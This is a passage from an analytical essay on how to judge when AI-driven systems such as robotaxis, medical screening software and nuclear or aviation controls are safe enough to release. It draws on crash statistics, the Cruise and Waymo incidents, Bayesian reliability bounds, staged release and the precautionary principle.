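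- **San Francisco, January 2025.** Several vehicles collided. Initial reports did not blame the Waymo.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** An 18-year-old motorcyclist collided with a Waymo as it turned, and seconds later a Chevrolet Camaro hit him and drove off, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025). Waymo reported that the motorcycle had struck the rear corner of its car.
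- **Dallas, August 2026.** In the police's preliminary account, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he came into contact with an empty Waymo. Waymo reported that its car had slowed to about 5 mph.

Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. The count could also change. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a November 2026 crash in Phoenix in which a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo and suffered life-threatening injuries.

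Two of the three fatal crashes happened within the 271 million miles. With two fatal crashes, the required distance is about 578 million miles, and Waymo has driven less than half of that. The record so far shows with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is at most one fatal crash per 43 million miles, which is roughly twice the average American death rate. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as the average driver, three fatal crashes would be expected over this distance, and there would be a 42% chance of two or fewer.

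That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts deaths per mile, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A fair human benchmark would also count every driver involved in a fatal crash, including those who did nothing wrong. BMW's approach of leaving out unpreventable crashes might reduce Waymo's count to zero, but the human count would then need the same exclusion.

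The few data points available don't support the assumption that deaths have fallen by 95%, as serious injuries have. Among human drivers, the expected figures are about three deaths to 58 serious crashes. If both fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious ones, its proportion is much higher. Three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to extrapolate from injuries to deaths. Waymo doesn't claim a reduction in deaths and says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect one. It points instead to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

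### Disputes about the comparison

Critics have several complaints about the benchmark. Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, that severe crashes are few, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo's cities also have little snow, and its adjustment accounts for where people drive but not the time of day. Because the comparison leaves out freeways, it can't show whether California was right to order Waymo off them in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". The order followed encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

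Most of these complaints limit where the result applies, but others could change the result itself. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, which probably understates Waymo's reduction in those crashes.

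The count of three serious crashes is less certain. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report classes somebody as incapacitated or killed, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. In the federal reports for June 2025 to July 2026 alone, Reyes found four Waymo incidents labelled as serious with hospitalization. Those labels use a different definition, and some of the four may already be among Waymo's three. But even if Waymo had missed all four, the total would be seven crashes against 58 expected, a reduction of 88%.

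Some also suspect that the cars injure fewer people because they often drive empty. Waymo replies that its figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is inside, show a similar reduction. This reply is convincing for injuries in general.

**Changing software.** The 271 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software, and separating them would leave too few crashes for most comparisons. Waymo's cars drove almost four fifths of those miles after January 2025, so most of the data comes from newer versions. Waymo's March 2026 update put the reduction in serious crashes at 92% after 170 million miles. It was then 94% after 220 million and 95% after 271 million. The last two figures imply that Waymo's cars had no more serious crashes over about 51 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about eight.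 So there is no sign that the updates have made the cars less safe.

The next update would need its own record. At four million miles a week, it would take about a month without a serious crash to show that the update's serious-crash rate was below the human rate. A change in the rate of all injury crashes would show up sooner.

Waymo's safety record is weak evidence about other companies' cars. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, and according to IIHS only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. A rival can cite Waymo as proof that a driverless car can injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but without the rival's mileage, regulators can't check whether its own car, which has different sensors and software, does too. IIHS president David Harkey considers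 current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion.

### Who bears the risk

A system that lowers the average risk can still increase the risk to a particular group. Suppose human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and a driverless car would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths would rise from 20 to 30. Airbags are a real example of a safety device that has also killed people. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had saved about 50,000 American lives by 2017, and that 320 deaths had been attributed to them by the start of 2009. Early airbags endangered people who sat improperly or too close, and manufacturers later improved the designs.

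One remedy is to require that the system be safer than human drivers for each group of road users separately. Waymo does well on this test for the groups it reports, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. For smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, there would be too few crashes to compare, and learned components tend to handle such rare cases worst.

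A passenger chooses to get into a driverless car, but the risk also falls on people who never agreed to it, such as the cyclist in the next lane. The German commission's ninth rule forbids those who create the risks of travel from sacrificing people who are not involved. Supporters of early release reply that the cyclist never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and that replacing them lowers her risk. I find this persuasive as long as her risk does fall.

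The commission considered a similar case, how to program a car to minimise casualties, and compared it to compulsory vaccination. Vaccination harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody knows who will be harmed. The commission required the programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally. The comparison does not hold for a car that often fails to detect people in dark clothes on unlit roads, because those who walk home from night shifts would know in advance that they were the likely victims.

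### Safer than which driver?

"Human drivers" can mean several things. Waymo's published comparison uses everyone on the road in the same area, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Its simulations use a sober driver who is watching the danger. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The UN rules refer to a competent and careful driver. Taxi drivers might be the most natural comparison for a robotaxi, but Waymo knows of no suitable public data on their crashes and mileage.

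Whether a system counts as safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose impaired or distracted people drive a tenth of all miles and crash ten times as often as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times the careful driver's. A car that is 20% safer than average crashes about 1.5 times as often as a careful driver, so a sober, attentive person who switched to it would be in more danger. Society might still gain if the car mostly replaced drunk drivers.

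Waymo's record on serious injuries would still be better than that of human drivers under a much stricter comparison. If careful drivers had only a quarter of the average rate, they would have had about 14 serious crashes over the same miles, against Waymo's three. Their real rate can't be calculated because there are no mileage figures for careful drivers. For a car that is only 10% safer than average, like the one in RAND's early-release example, the decision would depend almost entirely on which driver the company compared it with.

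## The view that release should come in stages

If nobody can bound a system's risk beforehand, supporters of staged release would let it operate on a small scale, watch it closely, and expand its use only as its record grows. Drug companies test medicines this way, and some AI developers open access to new models in steps. Waymo began with a small service in Phoenix, and it can now compare its injury record with that of human drivers only because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

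The rule seems sensible, but common sense isn't enough to determine how large the next step may be. Three researchers at City, University of London, have worked out an answer.

### A safety claim that is 90% likely to be right

In their slides, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, consider a system whose makers argue carefully that it will fail at most once in a million missions. A mission might be a flight or a car journey. An assessor reads the argument and is 90% sure that it is correct. If it is wrong, the assessor has no idea how bad the system is, and in the worst case it fails every time. The risk on the first mission could therefore be as high as

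0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1,

or 10%, which is a hundred thousand times the advertised figure. Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the argument. If the makers argued for one failure in a billion instead, and the assessor was still 90% sure, the first mission would be no safer on this reckoning.

The 10% is an upper limit, and few people believe that an aircraft with a mistake in its safety argument would crash on every flight. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, uses a milder example in which one new airliner model in ten turns out to crash once in a hundred flights. A passenger on a newly certified model still accepts a crash risk of about one in a thousand per flight.

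A single safe mission rules out the worst case, and the limit then falls quickly. Suppose that a sound system never fails and that a flawed one fails with probability *q* on each mission. After *n* safe missions, the chance that the next one fails is

0.1 · *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − *q*)ⁿ].

The system would probably have failed already if *q* were large, and the next mission is in little danger if *q* is tiny. The formula gives its highest value, about 0.04/*n*, when *q* is close to 1/*n*. The worst-case risk is therefore about 0.4% after ten safe missions and 0.004% after a thousand. This is conservative Bayesian inference again. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* proves that no other prior consistent with the assessor's 90% gives a higher risk. If even a sound system fails once in a million missions, the worst-case risk levels off near that rate instead of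 falling towards zero.

However, 0.04/*n* is the risk of the next mission only. A flaw that causes one failure in a million missions will almost certainly stay hidden for the first thousand, so a thousand safe missions hardly reduce the assessor's doubt about a flaw of that kind. If the system stays in service long enough, the flaw will cause a failure. The same assumptions give these limits for longer periods:

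| Further operation, compared with the clean record so far | Highest chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| A tenth as much | 0.4% |
| As much again | 2.6% |
| 3 times as much | 4.9% |
| 10 times as much | 7.3% |
| 100 times as much | 9.5% |
| No limit | 10% |

Starting with a small release reduces the number of people exposed when a flaw first causes harm, though it does not remove the flaw. Suppose a flaw causes one crash per million miles, each car drives 100 miles a day, and engineers need three weeks after the first crash to find and fix the cause. In those three weeks, a fleet of 10,000 cars would have about 21 more crashes, while a fleet of 100 would most likely have none.

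The first failure happens whether or not a system is released in stages, so staged release works well when that failure is small, somebody notices it, and engineers can correct the cause before the next one. It would be a poor way to introduce a system whose first failure could kill thousands of people.

### How fast a fleet can grow

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turned this reasoning into a method for planning a fleet in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation over which the assessor can be, say, 95% sure that nothing will go wrong. For an assessor who was initially 90% sure that the system had no dangerous faults, the horizon is three times the operation completed so far. If a fleet of fixed size ran for a year and nothing went wrong, it could run for three more years.

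A growing fleet has a shorter horizon. If new cars join at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, so the fleet covers four times the distance in twice the time. After one year without a mishap, the horizon is therefore one more year. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, which assumes slightly stronger initial confidence, five industrial vehicles run for two years without a mishap. The horizon is then ten years, but it drops to about ten months if the owner starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above fifteen months.

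The method best suits vehicles in mines and factories, because some have safety monitors so simple that these may contain no dangerous faults. For cars sold to the public, Bishop and colleagues recommend it only for the early period, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident, and in this model a single accident destroys all confidence. They also warn that repairs to a learned component might make its failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement.

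The early risk falls a great deal if the makers can support a weaker backup claim. If they can show that even a flawed system would fail at most once in a thousand missions, the risk on the first mission drops from 10% to about one in 10,000. After about a thousand safe missions, the record alone supports the same limit and the backup claim stops helping, but by then it has lowered the risk during the period when people know least about the system. The campus shuttle's top speed of 8 mph supports a backup claim of this kind, because a collision at that speed will rarely cause a serious injury even if the argument about the shuttle's lidar monitor is wrong.

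### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 California's utilities commission let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire truck on an emergency call, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles limited how many cars Cruise could run at once, the kind of step back that staged release requires. But *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise kept expanding within the limit and planned to launch in other cities.

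On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had not known that its software could mistake a collision with a person low on the ground for a side impact and then pull the car out of traffic. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman notes that the investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was an unknown hazardous scenario of the kind that ISO 21448 addresses. Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable that a car could throw a pedestrian into the next lane. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious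 injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so more test driving would have been an unreliable way to find it.

The crash was obvious, but regulators were slow to learn about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day (Cruise, 2024). Nobody from Cruise pointed it out to the DMV. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to play the full video and that a poor internet connection probably interfered. But California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video ended at the car's first stop, and that the department learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

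The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere, and then recalled the software in 950 of them. Its engineers wrote an update that would have kept the car still after the collision.

But Cruise had kept driving for more than three weeks. Its leaders justified this by citing the company's overall safety record and calling the crash an extremely rare event. They were probably right that it was rare. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day between the crash and the halt, Cruise's estimate implies a 2% to 20% chance of a second such collision. But Cruise did not complete that estimate until 26 October, so its leaders did not have it when they decided to keep driving.

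### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's failures around school buses were much smaller and more frequent. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the signals were still active.

Outsiders revealed the problem. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station aired a video of one such case in September 2025, and that NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own bus camera footage. According to FOX 7 Austin, the district found 20 violations since August.

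Waymo updated the software by early November and filed a recall in December. The recall covers versions released from 20 August onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. But Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted violations since May, so the August release can't be the whole explanation.

The failures were frequent enough that Austin could check the repair within weeks. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports an average of 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, about three would be expected in the two weeks after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The district counted five, according to Transport Topics. On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

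Waymo kept driving at those times. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. There was no crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

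In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents came after the repair (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026). If that means the violations have stopped, the correction took about six months from the Atlanta video.

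These failures were almost ideal for staged release because they were visible, countable and, as far as anyone has reported, harmless. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road for about eight hours on school days until a few weeks without a failure showed that the repair worked. It kept them driving, and the safety of children at bus stops depended on luck in the meantime.

### Trials in medicine

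Drug trials usually begin with 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, then expand to up to several hundred patients and later to as many as 3,000. If none of 3,000 patients has a given side effect, the 3/*p* rule supports an upper limit of one case per thousand. Doctors discover rarer effects only once the drug is on sale, which is why regulators keep collecting reports.

A stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. In London in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412 at intervals of about ten minutes. Animal tests had not revealed that it could set off a violent immune reaction in people. The men began to fall ill about an hour after their doses, when all six had already received the drug. Intensive care saved all six, and the official inquiry recommended that doctors in such trials treat one person first and wait.

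Sweden's trial of AI in breast screening shows how researchers can measure a risk when the outcome is common enough to count. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or screening with AI support. The AI gave each image a risk score, and in most cases only one radiologist then read it. Nobody knew whether this would lead radiologists to miss more cancers. Missed cancers often surface as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

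The organisers checked for harm before the trial ended. After 80,000 women had enrolled, they confirmed that AI-supported screening was finding more than three cancers per thousand women, a minimum they had set in advance. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported 6.1 per thousand with AI support and 5.1 with standard screening.

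Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be chance, but the 95% interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, and the organisers had decided beforehand to accept anything below 20% more. The trial could produce this bound because interval cancers occurred in between one and two of every thousand women, far more often than cars kill people.

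The trial result applies to the version of the software that the radiologists used, and manufacturers want to update their software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can now approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In its 2024 guidance on such plans for AI, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it plans, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks it expects. A company might plan to retrain its software on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if that version still finds a stated share of cancers. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

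Such a plan works when the manufacturer can measure the important failures on a set of labelled images before the update reaches patients. A carmaker could write a similar plan for failures involving school buses, but not for the death rate, which it can't measure that way.

### Consent, updates and pressure to expand

Staged release tests AI on people who never agreed to take part. The Swedish organisers told women about the trial and let them opt out. The woman in San Francisco and the families in Austin had no such choice. The Austin families' school district asked for a pause but did not get one.

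Supporters reply that people share the road with learner drivers without signing anything, and public authorities consent on their behalf. This argument is reasonable if the authorities know the risk and can refuse it. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis getting in their way, but Koopman notes that city officials have no regulatory power over the vehicles. The public also rarely hears about the kind of doubt in the 90% example. Bishop and colleagues suggest commercial and political pressure as one reason, and ask who would want to defend "gambling with people's lives". An authority that has seen only the one-in-a-million claim has not consented to a possible 10% risk.

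Companies can also reduce the danger to bystanders before they have evidence of safety. Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided dragging a pedestrian its car had hit by keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still developing, or by requiring a remote assistant's approval before the car moved again. Both measures cost money and slow the service down, but that seems fair when a company is testing on public streets.

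Updates pose a different problem because they weaken the record that is supposed to justify the next stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises several methods for using evidence from before a change to assess the system after it. But these methods rely on assumptions about improvement, which the August release gives reason to doubt.

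A company can instead stage each update, giving it to a tenth of the fleet first. This protects people only against frequent failures. If a tenth of Waymo's cars in Austin had carried the faulty software, violations would have occurred about once every seven weeks instead of 1.5 times a week. If Waymo updated its software weekly, it would have put several newer versions on the road before the first violation.

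Expected revenue makes the next stage hard for a company to refuse. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that in June 2023 the head of General Motors repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. A company hoping for that much revenue will treat each clean stage as proof that it can expand, even though most of the original 10% doubt can remain when it operates ten times as much as before.

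The usual remedy is to decide in advance what record permits the next step and what event forces a step back, as the Swedish organisers did, and to give the decision to someone who does not profit from expansion. California's DMV had that authority over Cruise and used it twice, but it relied on another agency for facts that Cruise had not volunteered. Similarly, NHTSA first learned about the school buses from a television report. A regulator supervising a staged release therefore needs its own access to the cars' recordings, or witnesses with their own cameras, like Austin's bus drivers.

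## The view that release should wait until safety is shown

Engineers cannot release a nuclear reactor's protection system in stages, the way Waymo released its cars, because the system has to work the first time a serious fault occurs. A failure could harm people across a region. When the first failure might be large, some people would keep a system out of use until its makers have shown that it is safe, or limit it to a role where they have to show much less.

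People who want release to wait until safety is shown argue that makers should not claim a reliability they cannot demonstrate. They also argue that if the worst outcome is bad enough, it should count for more than the likely benefits.

### When nobody can demonstrate the required reliability

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper showed how little a clean test record proves, and it also criticized how aviation authorities certified software. The authorities had set no numerical requirement for software errors because they did not have enough confidence in any method of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the one-in-a-billion requirement for aircraft came from a risk analysis, it had to cover every cause of failure, including software. In their view, the authorities demanded a very low failure probability and then accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification"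 because nobody could prove that the software achieved it.

They preferred to design the wider system so that it doesn't depend on ultra-reliable software, for example by adding a separate safety mechanism. They were sceptical about adding a computer to a plant that already runs within its risk limits if the computer would have to be almost perfect. They were more lenient about fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands, because those computers can also protect against pilot error. But they asked the designers of these aircraft to allow for the weak evidence when weighing costs and benefits. In *The Risks of Software*, a Scientific American article for general readers, they similarly suggested that a computer's role may have to be limited when its reliability is uncertain.

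Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Society could deploy such a system with limited confidence that it met its safety requirements, or not deploy it. It could also set looser requirements, at least early in the system's life, and argue openly about how much risk is acceptable.

Some requirements had since become stricter. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

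Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who had cited them as setting a universal limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They thought it absurd to apply the same figure to a few lines of code in a reactor and to a national air traffic control network.

Their argument creates a problem for anyone who wants to wait, because even if a system achieved ultra-high reliability, nobody would know until it had run for a very long time. A rule of "no release until safety is shown" could therefore keep a safe driverless car off the road forever, since most of the missing evidence can only come from driving. Waiting makes more sense when engineers use the time to redesign the system, prove some of its properties or collect a record from a less dangerous use. The 2011 review criticizes engineers for collecting little evidence of this kind. For example, nobody recorded how often a "proved"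 property turned out to be false.

### Sizewell B and its backup

The English nuclear plant Sizewell B shows how strict the cautious view can be in practice. Its builders wanted a computer to detect faults, drop the control rods that shut down the reactor and start the emergency pumps. The nuclear engineer Welbourne writes in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that regulators in many countries want fewer than about one radioactive release per million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so the protection must fail at most once in ten million demands.

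Nobody could show this by testing a single computer system. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report by a group advising on British nuclear safety, put the average length of a test at Sizewell B at five minutes. At that speed, one test rig would need the following times:

| Claim | Failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence | Time on one rig |
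|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 4,600 | 16 days |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| At most 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 437 years |

Sizewell B therefore used two systems. The requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands for the computer and at most one in 10,000 for a hard-wired backup. If the two fail independently, they fail together at most once in 10 million demands, which is the required figure.

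A minister told the British Parliament that the backup would protect only against the "less unlikely" faults (Hansard, 1989). This can be enough, because a rare fault needs less reliable protection. If a fault occurs once in a thousand years and the computer fails to respond once in a thousand times, both happen together once in a million years.

In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister states that nuclear inspectors would not consent to the use of the protection software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. Welbourne cites a figure of 250 person-years of work to justify about 100,000 lines of code. That work supported a claim of one failure in a thousand demands, which is modest by aviation standards.

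The calculation still assumes that the two systems fail independently, which Butler and Finelli showed engineers cannot establish by testing. A software bug will not disable a hard-wired system, so the assumption is much safer here than for two computer programs. But an earthquake or a fire could disable both systems, and engineers who misunderstood the reactor could build the same mistake into each. Welbourne lists fire barriers, separate air conditioning and earthquake testing among the precautions needed.

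A very simple backup has another advantage, which Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, describes. Such a backup may be perfect, in the sense that it contains no design fault that could ever cause a failure. Leaving aside worn-out parts, the two systems can fail together only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. So

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

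The main system's failure rate can be multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect, because whether the backup is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. A difficult demand may make both systems more likely to fail, but it cannot add a flaw to the backup's design. If the main system fails once in a thousand demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. An assessor still has to justify the 1%, and may have to allow for mistakes that affect both estimates.

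Other countries accepted computers in both roles. According to Welbourne, a series of French reactors had a main system rated at about one failure in 10,000 demands and a simpler computerised system rated at one in 100. Darlington, in Canada, had two different computer systems, each rated at about one in 10,000. When that project was well advanced, Canadian regulators demanded much more evidence, including about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. By the 3/*p* rule, those tests show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was at most about one in 3,300 demands, so the claim of one in 10,000 also relied on analysis of the software.

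Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) later applied similar limits to foreign designs. It questioned a figure of about one software failure in 100,000 demands for the AP1000 reactor, because the lowest rate normally allowed for computer-based safety systems was one in 10,000. For the UK EPR, ONR asked for a safety case that covered a new non-computerised backup and revised reliability figures. The designers had made the reactor depend less on its computers, as Littlewood and Strigini had recommended in 1993.

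A driverless car is harder to protect in this way. Shutting down a reactor and cooling it is a safe response to almost any serious fault, and a simple device can trigger it. Stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, so the car's backup usually needs learned components too.

For high-integrity nuclear systems, Littlewood and colleagues advised against neural networks because the networks can behave unpredictably and engineers cannot readily check their recommendations. British regulators are now more open to trying them. A pilot project described by ONR concluded that the reliability of AI systems is hard to substantiate and that operators should introduce them in phases. A route map from ONR (2026) compares the risk of deployment with how autonomous the system is and what its failure would cause. Under it, an operator could try a learned component where a mistake would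 do little harm while keeping it away from reactor shutdown.

### Assurance levels in aviation

Aircraft makers cannot give every computer a hard-wired backup, since modern flight controls do more than simple hardware could. Regulators instead accept evidence about how developers wrote and checked the software.

Rushby sets out the rough calculation behind the requirement of one failure in a billion hours. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, and each subsystem can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours.

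The software standard DO-178B, which DO-178C replaced in 2011 with few changes, does not require developers to demonstrate such a rate. It assigns software to a level according to the harm its failure could cause and sets objectives for each level. One objective is that tests exercise every decision in the code. The last column below gives the failure rates that Rushby associates with each kind of harm.

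| Level | Possible effect of a failure | Objectives | Associated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 1 in a billion hours |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| C | Major | 57 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

Rushby asks how eight more objectives could make Level B software a hundred times more reliable than Level C. The step from B to A is even more puzzling, because it adds only one objective. Developers must test that each condition in a decision affects the result on its own. These tests may well find more mistakes, but they cannot measure a failure rate because they are not a representative sample of flights.

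Aviation regulators approve aircraft based on a process whose effect on reliability nobody has measured. Aviation is therefore a poor example of waiting until safety is shown, if "shown" means demonstrating the required failure rate.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, defend the process. They note that DO-178C itself warns against reading a failure rate into a level. They also doubt that failure rates make sense for most software, because what a program does can depend on what it did before. One of their examples is a program with a counter that goes back to zero after 65,535 runs. It works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February, so it can run without failure for four years and then fail the next day. (Tudor's company sells a verification tool that the paper recommends.)

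Their main evidence is the safety record. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and in nearly thirty years no passenger airliner had been lost because software developed under the standard failed to meet its requirements. This impressive record is the best reason to trust the process, though it did not exist when the first passengers flew. It also does not demonstrate the billion-hour figure. If all 27,000 jets flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need 37 years to complete the three billion hours that the 3/*p* rule requires.

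It offers little evidence about learned components, because it covers only failures to meet written requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight control software met its requirements, which let it push the nose down after a single faulty sensor reading. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are the weak point of aviation software. A learned component has no complete written requirements for the process to check it against.

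Aviation regulators have accordingly been cautious about learned components, in effect postponing the most dangerous uses while allowing safer ones to go ahead. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguished "learned" AI, whose behaviour developers fix before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. It proposed to move step by step, gaining experience in lower-risk uses first. The European regulator, EASA, published guidance the same year on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance left more autonomous systems for later and covered only components that finish their training before they enter service.

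### The precautionary principle

Another argument for waiting is based on the stakes, and it usually appeals to the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This rules out a bad excuse for inaction, but it does not specify when a regulator should refuse a release.

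Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids everything, because every choice might cause serious harm. For example, the rule forbids releasing a driverless car because it might kill a child, but it also forbids keeping the car off the road because that might lead to deaths too.

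The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. It tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only if

- they have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes,
- they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and
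- the other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.

Only realistic threats count, so nobody has to consider every disaster they can imagine.

Suppose a company wants to run a reactor's protection system on a neural network, with no backup, because the network is cheaper than a hard-wired system. This case meets all three conditions because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the network is to fail, the saving matters little compared with a radioactive release, and such a release is unacceptable. The company should therefore keep the hard-wired system.

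Gardiner's principle gives no reason to delay a robotaxi service. The second condition fails because the service's supporters expect it to save many lives, a gain that people care about a great deal. The third is doubtful because the authorities can stop the service after the first bad crash, as California did with Cruise. Since the principle does not forbid everything, Sunstein's objection works only against the stronger versions.

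People can still disagree about whether the conditions hold. Littlewood and colleagues thought that computers could make nuclear plants safer, for instance through better monitoring, so the benefits might not be only financial. The requirement that threats be realistic is also hard to apply to unknown hazardous scenarios, because people can't judge whether a threat is realistic before they have thought of it. The engineers of one test car, for example, had not thought of a kangaroo in mid-hop until the car met one.

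### Comparing the decision rules

Under Gardiner's principle, a decision-maker should use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Two other rules can give different answers. Suppose a system is either sound or flawed, and a company can release it fully, release it in stages or wait. The payoffs are invented, and waiting has a payoff of zero.

| Option | If sound | If flawed | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value with a 10% chance of a flaw |
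|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −10 |
| Staged release | 60 | −80 | −80 | 80 | 46 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

**Maximin**, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, favors waiting because the worst outcome of waiting is zero. It doesn't account for how likely a flaw is or how much a sound system would achieve. Maximin would favor waiting even if staged release could either gain a million or lose one.

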